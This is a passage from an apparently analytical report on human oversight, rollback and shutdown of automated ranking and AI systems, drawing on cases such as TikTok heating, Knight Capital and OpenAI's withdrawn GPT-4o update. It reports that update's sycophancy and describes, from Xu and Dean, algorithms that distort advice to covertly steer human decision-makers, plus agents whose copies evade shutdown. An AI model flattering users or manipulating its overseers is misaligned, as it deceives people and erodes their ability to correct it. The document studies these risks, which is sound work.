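Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them. The levels also measure effort rather than power, so holding back one post by a president may matter more than a week of lower scores for new accounts. The distinction between intervening and reconfiguring is more useful. If reviewers restore the same kind of post every day, engineers should probably change the rule that keeps removing it.

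### Staff who promote posts by hand

Owners can have their staff override the ranker directly. Emily Baker-White's January 2023 Forbes article, *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral*, reported that employees of TikTok and its parent company could push chosen videos into users' feeds until they reached a certain number of views. According to an internal document, these "heated" videos accounted for about 1–2% of all daily views. The company used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some employees misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people close to them.

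Heating lets staff choose a video and the size of its audience, which they can't do by changing the scoring formula. An engineer who raises the weight on replies, for example, can only guess which videos will benefit. However, heating a dull video doesn't make people like it.

A month later, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton described a cruder case at Twitter in Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*. During the Super Bowl, a post by President Biden got about 29 million views, while a similar one by Musk got about 9 million. Musk's staff called in engineers overnight. By the next afternoon, the engineers had changed the code to multiply the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, and his posts filled many people's feeds.

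Both reports rely partly on unnamed employees, though TikTok acknowledged that it promotes some videos. They show that an owner can decide what millions of people see within a day, without understanding the model or changing the objective. But this works only for posts that someone has picked out or a group that is easy to define, such as everything by one author. Musk's engineers could not have given every truthful post the same treatment without software to recognize which posts were truthful.

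### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers handle the cases that executives never hear about. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and describes cases where they were not met.

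The first condition is causal power: the reviewer's action must make a real difference. A reviewer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or the employer ignores the reviewer's decisions. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

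Reviewers also need epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough, though not perfectly, to recognize a risk and know what to do about it. For a moderator, this may include knowing that a phrase is a threat in one town and a joke in another.

The third condition is self-control. Reviewers must be able to choose an action and carry it out, which requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. By contrast, the EDPS notes that content moderators often have only seconds to judge a post, and that many review violent material without psychological support.

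Finally, reviewers need fitting intentions, meaning they must want to reduce the risk. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system sent welfare recipients demands to repay money they had supposedly been overpaid. Employees were responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them, but management rewarded them for issuing a lot of notices, and many went out without a proper check.

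An experiment by the European Commission's research center, which the EDPS summarizes, suggests that reviewers' intentions depend heavily on their employer. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

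Sterz and colleagues define the conditions in terms of "sufficient" power and knowledge, so a reviewer who meets them is effective almost by definition. The conditions are more useful for explaining why a review process fails. They also matter for blame, because Sterz and colleagues argue that meeting the first three makes a person morally responsible. People seem to sense this connection. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

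### How often reviewers override

Reviewers in different institutions override automated recommendations at very different rates:

| Who decides | What the software recommends | Share of cases in which they depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks at Polish job centers | How much help an unemployed person gets | Just under 1% |
| Spanish police using VioGén | The risk of further domestic violence | 5% |
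| Canadian prison staff | A prisoner's security level | 25% |
| American judges in a field trial | Conditions for release before trial | 30% |

The Polish figure comes from early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the Spanish one from an external audit that the EDPS cites, and the Canadian one from testimony to parliament recorded by openparliament.ca (2023). The figure for judges comes from *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts.

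A low override rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it. The second explanation fits Poland better, because clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the software influenced anyone either. If judges working alone would make the recommended decision in 65% of cases, and judges who see the recommendation make it in 70%, the software has raised agreement by only 5 percentage points. The field trial allowed this kind of comparison because some of its 1,891 cases went to judges without the software's recommendation. The rate of errors about reoffending didn't differ significantly between judges who saw recommendations and judges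 who didn't. In a laboratory study that the review also covers, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

*Man and machine* concludes that such results don't suggest judges rely too much on software. This seems right for the courts studied, most of which are American. But the conclusion may not apply to a clerk in a job center or a moderator with a quota, who have far less independence than a judge.

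People worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

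The run of correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, but real systems that are usually right also encourage trust. Explanations may not help. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

People sometimes catch the software's mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who take calls about possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. The software sometimes showed them the wrong risk score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These rates would have been equal if the workers had followed only the displayed score, but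 they also used other information, such as what the caller told them.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm when they departed from it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against adults. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct. Another study in the review found that judges in Virginia who departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

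Lazcoz and de Hert point out that nobody can detect automation bias by looking at a single decision. A reviewer who agrees with the software may have thought hard about the case. An organization has to look at many decisions, preferably including some where it knows the right answer. Airport security does this by adding fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images and then telling them which ones they missed. A platform could similarly give its moderators some posts with deliberately wrong labels. It could also have them record their own judgment before showing them the software's.

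### Steering a reviewer through advice

A reviewer who never simply accepts the software's recommendation may still be controlled by its designer. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, consider an algorithm that predicts how a particular judge will respond to its advice and adjusts the advice to get the decision its designer wants. They use "judge" to mean anyone who makes the final decision.

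In one of their examples, a loan manager is too cautious about applicants who will probably repay. If the algorithm reports a probability n, the manager acts as if it were

g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))

In terms of odds, the manager in effect takes the square root of what the algorithm reports. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The manager treats these as 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67, and may turn down a good applicant. To get the manager to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The manager still makes every decision and would appear in the records as regularly departing from the advice.

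Xu and Dean show that the algorithm can often learn the manager's habits from past decisions, even if all its earlier advice was honest. It needs cases that looked the same to the manager but came with different recommendations, which show how much the advice affects the manager's decisions. The past cases must also vary enough to separate the effects of the other things the manager considers.

This kind of steering can fail in several ways. The simplest is that no advice would lead the judge to the decision the designer wants. For example, if a judge never treats people accused of a certain crime as more than 60% likely to appear in court, no recommendation will produce the decision that fits an 80% chance.

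Steering also becomes harder if the judge notices it. Suppose a judge wants to be lenient and doubles the odds in the defendant's favor. When the true odds are 1 to 1, the algorithm reports 1 to 2, and the judge's doubling brings them back to 1 to 1. Once the judge realizes this, they multiply by four instead and get the 2 to 1 they wanted. The algorithm then reports 1 to 4. As this continues, the reports become too extreme to be informative.

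Xu and Dean also analyze what happens when the algorithm and the judge anticipate each other. If the two disagree about the right decision, the algorithm can convey only a rough range, such as "between 0.4 and 0.7", because the judge would use a more precise figure to get their own way. If the disagreement is extreme, the advice contains no information.

These results assume that the algorithm knows everything the judge knows, and that the judge always responds to the same advice in the same way. The first assumption doesn't hold for the child-abuse workers, who learned things from callers that the software didn't have. The results therefore show the best a designer could achieve, and the small effects of real advice on American judges suggest that current tools fall far short of it.

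Override rates may not show who is in control. Xu and Dean warn that a company could secretly use an algorithm that distorts its advice to steer human reviewers toward the decisions the company wants, while the reviewers remain accountable for them. A platform company can also influence moderators without distorting any advice, because its software chooses which posts they review.

### What users can change

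Users cannot set the weights, but they can change their own behavior. An item is reachable for a user if some change in that behavior would lead the system to recommend it. Sarah Dean, Sarah Rich and Benjamin Recht proposed this measure in *Recommendations and User Agency* (2020). It resembles Kalman's test of controllability, with the user's clicks and ratings as the inputs.

In an invented example, a ranker represents each user by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for interest in comedy and one for interest in news. Each post also has a comedy number and a news number on the same scale. To score a post for a user, the ranker multiplies their two comedy numbers, multiplies their two news numbers, and adds the results.

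| Post | Comedy | News | Score for a user with interests c and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sketch | 1 | 0 | c |
| B, a report | 0 | 1 | n |
| C, a satirical report | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4c + 0.4n |

Post C can never come first, because its score is at most 0.8 times the larger of c and n, and that larger number is the score of A or B. A user who loves satire could click on it for years without changing this, unless engineers retrained the model. If C's numbers were 0.6 and 0.6, a user with equal interests in comedy and news would see it first.

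Reachability depends on how far people scroll, since a user who likes only comedy would find C in second place. It also doesn't account for effort. A post that takes a thousand carefully chosen clicks to bring up counts as reachable, but few people will ever make those clicks.

Buttons such as "not interested" are supposed to reduce that effort. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons in 2022 with 22,722 volunteers, as Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky report in *Does This Button Work?*. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then estimated how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

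| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. The objection is fair when someone rejects one video and still gets others on the same subject, but people who press "not interested" presumably expect it to prevent more than one in nine unwanted recommendations. The results describe YouTube in 2022, and platforms have since added more direct controls.

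Instagram's topic feature, launched for short videos in December 2025, shows users a list of subjects it predicts they like and lets them add or remove some. Users can therefore see part of what the ranker has inferred about them as well as influence its rankings. Since early 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, have been able to write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see more or less of. Because the resulting change to their feed lasts for three days, it is an intervention in Herrmann's sense, at his fifth level.

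A platform that offers such controls can also weaken or remove them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that this dependence is itself a loss of freedom. He draws on a republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will and without accountability, even if that never happens. By that standard, even a user with excellent controls is unfree if the platform's owner could remove them. Hamilton makes a moral argument and does not measure how well controls work, but his argument explains why a legal right to a control is worth more than the same control offered as a favor.

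The EU's right to a feed without profiling is one example, though its usefulness depends on the design. Facebook and Instagram offered such a feed but returned users to the profiled one when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed. Meta said it would appeal. The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many people use the option, and a low number would be hard to interpret, because people might prefer the personalized feed or might have got tired of switching it off.

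### Feeds re-ranked by outsiders

Users can also get help from software that the platform doesn't control. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, describes a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model checked each batch of posts as it arrived for hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved such posts down in one experiment and up in another, while control groups kept X's order.

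The experiments involved 1,256 people and lasted ten days. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by about the same amount. This change is small, but large for such a short period. The researchers did not need permission from X, so they could test an effect that normally only the platform could study.

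An extension like this lets a user, or an organization the user trusts, choose a different objective for the feed. It goes further than X's own buttons because it can apply a standard that X's ranker doesn't use. But it worked in a web browser, while many people use the phone app, and X could break the extension by changing its website. It can also reorder only the posts that X sends, so it can move an angry post to the bottom of the page but can't replace it with a better one that X's software left out.

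## Rolling back a change and undoing its effects

A browser extension that moves angry posts down the page does not change X's ranker. If the ranker itself has got worse, X's engineers can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. This brings back the old feed only if nothing else has changed in the meantime.

Suppose a platform doubles the weight on replies in January and decides in April that the feed has become too angry. By then the change has spread well beyond the weight:

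| Layer | What has changed by April | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and code | The reply weight is twice as large | Enter the old number |
| The trained model | Engineers have retrained it on reactions to the angrier feed | Load a copy saved in December |
| The data | Three months of logs record those reactions | Find and remove the affected records |
| Habits and connections | Users follow new accounts, and authors have learned to start arguments | Persuade people to change back, or wait |
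| Consequences in the world | Friends have fallen out, and readers have acted on what they read | Repair the damage or compensate people, where possible |

Engineers can restore the weight in minutes because they have a record of the old number and need nobody's help to enter it. Restoring code can be harder, because if the new version has rewritten stored records in a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. Changes further down the table have reached more places, and more of those places are beyond the engineers' control.

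### Five days of a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. By its own account, it finished releasing the update on a Friday, watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff edited the system prompt, the written instructions the model gets before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

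The rollback was complete about five days after the release began. That is fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the update had gone from a small test group to full release in two days.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem partly because nobody had made sycophancy an explicit part of the hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some expert testers were more concerned about tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to treat a model's bad behavior as a reason to block future launches, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

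A rollback restores the old version, including its faults. Staff were already discussing sycophancy before the update, so the earlier GPT-4o was probably somewhat sycophantic too, and OpenAI announced further changes to training and the system prompt. The withdrawn update also included work on memory and fresher data, which users presumably lost in the rollback.

Restoring a model doesn't delete what ChatGPT has stored about its users, either. OpenAI had seen this stored memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Any notes saved during those five days could still influence the restored model's answers.

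### Contaminated logs and dependent systems

A ranker has the same difficulty, because it uses users' recent reactions as input. The first feed after a rollback therefore reflects what users clicked on in the faulty version. This effect should weaken as new reactions replace the old ones, unless the faulty version's records also go into training.

Suppose engineers remove a faulty version of their model after six days, then train its successor on the last 30 days of logs, which include those six. People normally reply to 4% of the posts they see, but under the faulty version they replied to 9% because it showed them more arguments. A crude model that learns only the average reply rate will learn 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%, which is a quarter above the normal rate.

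They can leave out the six days if the logs record which version chose each post. But this also removes everything else recorded on those days, such as reactions to an election. Later logs can also show effects of the change, because people may have followed new accounts during the six days.

Chatbots can have this problem too. If OpenAI kept training on users' ratings, the ratings from the days of the faulty update could have rewarded flattery in a later version. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say what it did with those ratings.

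The hidden dependencies that Sculley and colleagues described can also interfere with a rollback. For example, a notification system might alert users to any post with a predicted reply chance above 4%. The faulty ranker inflates all its predictions by half, users complain about too many alerts, and the notification team raises its threshold to 6%. When the ranking team restores the old model, a post needs a true reply chance of 6% to trigger an alert, so most alerts stop. To avoid this, the notification team would have to restore its 4% threshold at the same time as the ranking team restores the old model.

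### Removing data from a trained model

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular records from a model that has already learned from them. For the crude model above, this takes only arithmetic. The overall average was 5%, and the fifth of the records that came from the faulty days averaged 9%, so the rest averaged (5 − 0.2 × 9) / 0.8 = 4%. Retraining without the faulty days would give exactly the same answer.

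Engineers cannot subtract a record's effect from a neural network this way, because each record adjusts weights that earlier records have already shaped. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can find a record in the weights and delete it as they could in a database. The surest method is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. That may be affordable for a feed ranker, which engineers retrain often anyway, though they must not start from weights that the faulty data has influenced. Retraining from scratch is often too expensive for the largest AI models.

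Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods that give the same result as retraining. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without the data. Large models rarely meet this standard. One common weaker standard requires that, for any set S of possible models,

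P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining.

In much of the work called unlearning, researchers instead train a model to refuse questions on some subject, or make the right answer less likely, and then check that the answer no longer appears. Yoon and colleagues object that a model could pass this check by refusing everything, whereas a retrained model might still get some answers right. The information also tends to come back when someone rewords the question or asks it in another language, and it can come back after a little further training.

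Skills are harder to remove than facts. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics problems without permission. If the model later refuses to answer those problems but still solves similar ones, it may have kept the ability the data gave it. To find out, the company would have to know how well a model trained without that data would solve them.

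Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match retraining. This is the right standard for reversal, which aims to produce the model that would have existed without the data, but it is too narrow for a person who only wants a chatbot to stop repeating her address. Even a model trained without the data may produce unwanted results. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him.

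Removing data from the model may not be enough if other parts of the system hold copies. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that tests on models alone cannot establish that a whole system has forgotten something. An AI agent might delete a customer's medical record but keep a summary of it in its memory, which could put the information back at the next update. Xu and colleagues recommend tracing every copy and everything derived from it, then testing again after later updates. If another company holds a copy, its assurance that it deleted the data isn't proof.

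### Orders to destroy models

Regulators have sometimes avoided these problems by requiring companies to destroy the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did so in 2019, in the case of Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the order covered any algorithm that originated "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC settled with the photo app Everalbum, which had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. Everalbum had to delete those pictures and, within ninety days, destroy the models it had developed with its users' photos and videos.

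Destroying every copy of a model removes what it learned, but doesn't undo the benefit the company has already gained from it. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos of users of the dating site OkCupid, along with the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai had received the photos in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing and that the FTC's settlement with OkCupid involved no financial penalty.

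In another case involving a dependent system, South Korea's privacy regulator, PIPC (2025), ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether customers would have enough money for their purchases in Apple's App Store. Another payment company, Kakao Pay, had supplied its users' data without proper consent, at first to build the model and then every day for almost five years. Alipay kept updating the model with the new data and gave Apple scores on request. Destroying the model prevents new scores, but it doesn't change any decision that Apple based on the old ones. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reported that a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay in June 2026.

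American regulators may order companies to delete data and algorithms less often in future. At a conference in spring 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures", but he did not rule them out, according to Law360. They are extreme for a company whose model learned only a little from unlawful data. But until unlearning becomes reliable, the alternatives are to retrain the model or let the company keep what it gained.

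### What stays with users

No order can erase what people have learned from a feed. A habit may fade after the feed changes back, but slowly. If it loses 10% of its strength each month, 53% of its original strength (0.9⁶) remains after six months and 28% after a year. But if accounts that the user followed because of the faulty feed also restore 4% of the original strength each month, 72% remains after six months and it never falls below 40%.

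The seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues offers some evidence on whether people change back. About three-quarters of the 4,965 users who completed it had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people from both groups to a feed and paid them to keep to it. They could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for users of the chronological feed and off for users of the algorithmic one.

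| Outcome, in percentage points | Ranker turned on | Ranker turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Puts Republican policy priorities first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Each change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Sample size can't explain the difference, because the "off" comparison had more people (3,759) than the "on" comparison (1,206).

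Gauthier and colleagues think follow lists are part of the explanation. X's ranker led people to follow conservative activists, and those accounts still appear in a chronological feed. If participants who had moved to the algorithmic feed switched back, their follow lists would give them 60% more posts by conservative accounts. This estimate is less certain than the main results because it relies on the smaller number of people who ran a browser extension, but it directly measures what would remain after they returned to the old setting.

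The evidence that opinions persist is weaker. Nature Asia reported that the shift lasted, but the researchers did not follow anyone through both changes. They inferred persistence by comparing two groups that had chosen different feeds beforehand. The chronological group was older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw.

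Shifts in opinion might also fade too slowly to show up in seven weeks. If a shift faded by 10% a month, about 16% of it would be gone by then. Turning the ranker on moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. If the longtime users had once shifted by the same amount, they would have moved back by only about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little for this experiment to detect. The study is good evidence that switching off a ranker doesn't quickly undo its effects, but it can't establish that they are permanent.

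Authors also adapt to the ranker. If people have spent three months learning to write posts that start arguments, the restored ranker has more of those posts to rank than it had in December. The old weights should eventually discourage such posts, but some of the authors who wrote other kinds of posts may have left.

### What a rollback is worth

Someone who can roll back a change can stop a faulty version from affecting anyone else while keeping the service running. This makes it much safer to try changes whose effects nobody can predict. But they must have kept a good version and notice that something is wrong.

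Detecting a problem often takes longer than rolling back the change that caused it. OpenAI needed about three days to see the problem and two more to finish restoring the old model, so a faster rollback would have considerably reduced users' exposure. But if a platform takes a year to discover that its feed is harming people, cutting the rollback from a day to a minute reduces their exposure by less than 0.3%. Such a company would do better to spend its money on measuring harm.

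To help people already affected, whoever controls the system needs records of its decisions more than an old version of the software. A bank that knows which applications a faulty credit screener rejected can reassess them and offer the loans, though some applicants will have lost the house they wanted to buy. OpenAI could restore its earlier model, but the rollback did not restore the job of anyone who quit that week because ChatGPT praised the plan.

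Users cannot roll back a platform's model, but they can undo some of its effects on their own accounts. Someone who returns to X's chronological feed can unfollow the accounts that the ranking algorithm led her to, one at a time, if she remembers which they were. A platform that recorded where each follow came from could list those accounts and let her unfollow them all at once.

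## Switching off a system that earns the revenue

A rollback helps only if an earlier version was good enough to run. If none was, or if nobody yet knows what is going wrong, the owner can stop the system instead. On a feed this looks easy, because the platform can show posts newest first without predicting anything. Whether an owner can really do it depends on four separate abilities:

| Ability to stop | What the owner needs | How it can be missing |
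|---|---|---|
| Technical | A way to halt the system everywhere it runs | Copies run on machines the owner cannot reach |
| Organizational | Someone with the authority to stop it who knows when to do so | Staff hunt for the fault while the system keeps running |
| Economic | Enough money, or a good enough substitute, to get through the stop | The system brings in most of the revenue |
| Legal | Freedom to stop under contracts and the law | A contract promises customers uninterrupted service |

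Public debate is mostly about the technical obstacles to switching a system off. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But if the agent has released a computer worm, someone has to stop every copy, device by device. A feed ranker runs in its owner's data centers, so it is technically easy to switch off.

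Companies that sell AI services often also have broad legal freedom to suspend them. A legal article on Mondaq, a site that republishes commentary by law firms, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend its AI model Claude if the law prohibits the service or makes it materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

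The damage a faulty system does before it stops depends on how fast it does harm and how long people take to act:

loss before a stop = harm rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to execute)

On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through an automated router that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened. Knight's staff had installed new code on the router's servers in the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the function on.

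The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the code in 2005 and never retested the function. So when 212 small orders activated it, the router traded without limit. In about 45 minutes, the router made 4 million trades and left Knight with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars.

The average harm rate was about $10 million a minute ($460 million over 45 minutes). This figure is rough because the loss came from the positions and didn't build up evenly.

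Knight's staff could have detected the fault before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from.

Most of the delay came after that. Knight had no procedures for such an emergency, and the SEC concluded that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. If every server did equal damage, the damage would then have accumulated eight times as fast.

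The SEC's order doesn't divide the 45 minutes into stages, but suppose detection took 5 minutes, deciding took 35 and disconnecting took 5. A switch that worked in one minute would have saved about $40 million. A standing instruction to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have saved about $300 million if it had cut the decision to 5 minutes.

An automatic stop could have halted the trading far sooner. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions were building up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit within the first second. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies. Its staff also had a warning in October 2011, when a different system traded on test data and lost nearly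 $7.5 million. They fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

### Stop functions in trading

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's loss. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's certificate stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying, an error that the chief executive didn't notice.

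Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The settlement was under 3% of what the faulty router had already cost the firm, so the case probably mattered to other brokers mainly because it explained what the rule required. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised brokers to have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally.

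European Union Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders limits further damage but does not reverse completed trades, so at Knight it would not have reversed those the router had already made.

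The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the EU, and a case there shows that a mistaken order can do damage even when someone can cancel it. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order, a costly delay like the one at Knight. When British regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority found that no control would have rejected the whole order, that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that staff had taken too long to escalate alerts.

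### Why an owner may not use a working switch

Knight's owners had a strong reason to stop the router because they were losing their own money. A platform's owner often has a reason to keep a harmful feed running, because it earns the owner money and mainly harms other people.

Suppose that stopping a system costs $10 million and that the suspected harm, if it is real, comes to $200 million. If p is the probability that it is real, stopping saves p × $200 million on average. That exceeds the cost when p is above 10/200, or 5%. Other circumstances change the threshold:

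| Situation | Cost of stopping | Harm the owner counts | Stopping pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Other businesses depend on the system | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| A fallback preserves 80% of the value | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| The owner pays for only a quarter of the harm | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |

Organizations tend to depend more on an automated system the more successful it is. The Mondaq article gives the hypothetical example of an accounting firm whose AI agent signs up new clients, enters them in the billing system and runs the compliance checks. The firm might tolerate a few days without the agent, but several months could be disastrous. Papernot expects that as institutions automate more of their work, cutting off computing power will also stop many legitimate activities, at an "enormous" cost. If stopping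 a system ever costs more than the harm it causes, the owner would keep it running even if it was certainly harmful.

A fallback works only if someone maintains it. The accounting firm could switch to another AI provider, use an older model or go back to signing up clients by hand, but the last option requires employees who still know how to do it. Mondaq advises planning these alternatives and testing them before the system is stopped.

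The threshold also means that most justified stops will turn out to be unnecessary. An owner who stops ten systems, each with a 10% chance of causing the $200 million harm, spends $100 million and prevents $200 million of harm on average, but about nine of the ten stops will have been unnecessary. An executive who has halted a profitable product several times without finding a fault may not be allowed to do it again.

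Owners can also wait for more evidence, and sometimes they should. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the $200 million of harm would build up evenly over 100 days. If an investigation could settle the question in one day, waiting would cost 0.1 × ($2 million of harm + $10 million for a later stop), or $1.2 million on average, compared with $10 million for stopping at once. If the investigation took two months, waiting would cost about $13 million, so stopping at once would be cheaper. When harm happens as fast as it did at Knight, there is almost never time to investigate. When harm builds slowly, waiting one more day nearly always looks sensible, so an owner can keep waiting for a year unless someone sets a deadline.

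### What a feed loses without its ranker

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the obvious fallback for an algorithmic feed, which is to show the newest posts first. During the 2020 US election, the researchers assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either this feed or the platform's usual algorithmic one, and compared the groups over three months.

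Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Raw Story's *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* reports that users' political attitudes did not change and that Meta backed the research.

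Switching off the ranker is expensive because users spend less time on the platform. If a platform earns $50 million a day from advertising and revenue falls by a fifth without the ranker, the stop costs $10 million a day. An experiment on some users could overstate or understate the loss for the whole platform. If everyone got the chronological feed, for example, authors might post more often to stay near the top, and more people might leave for a rival platform.

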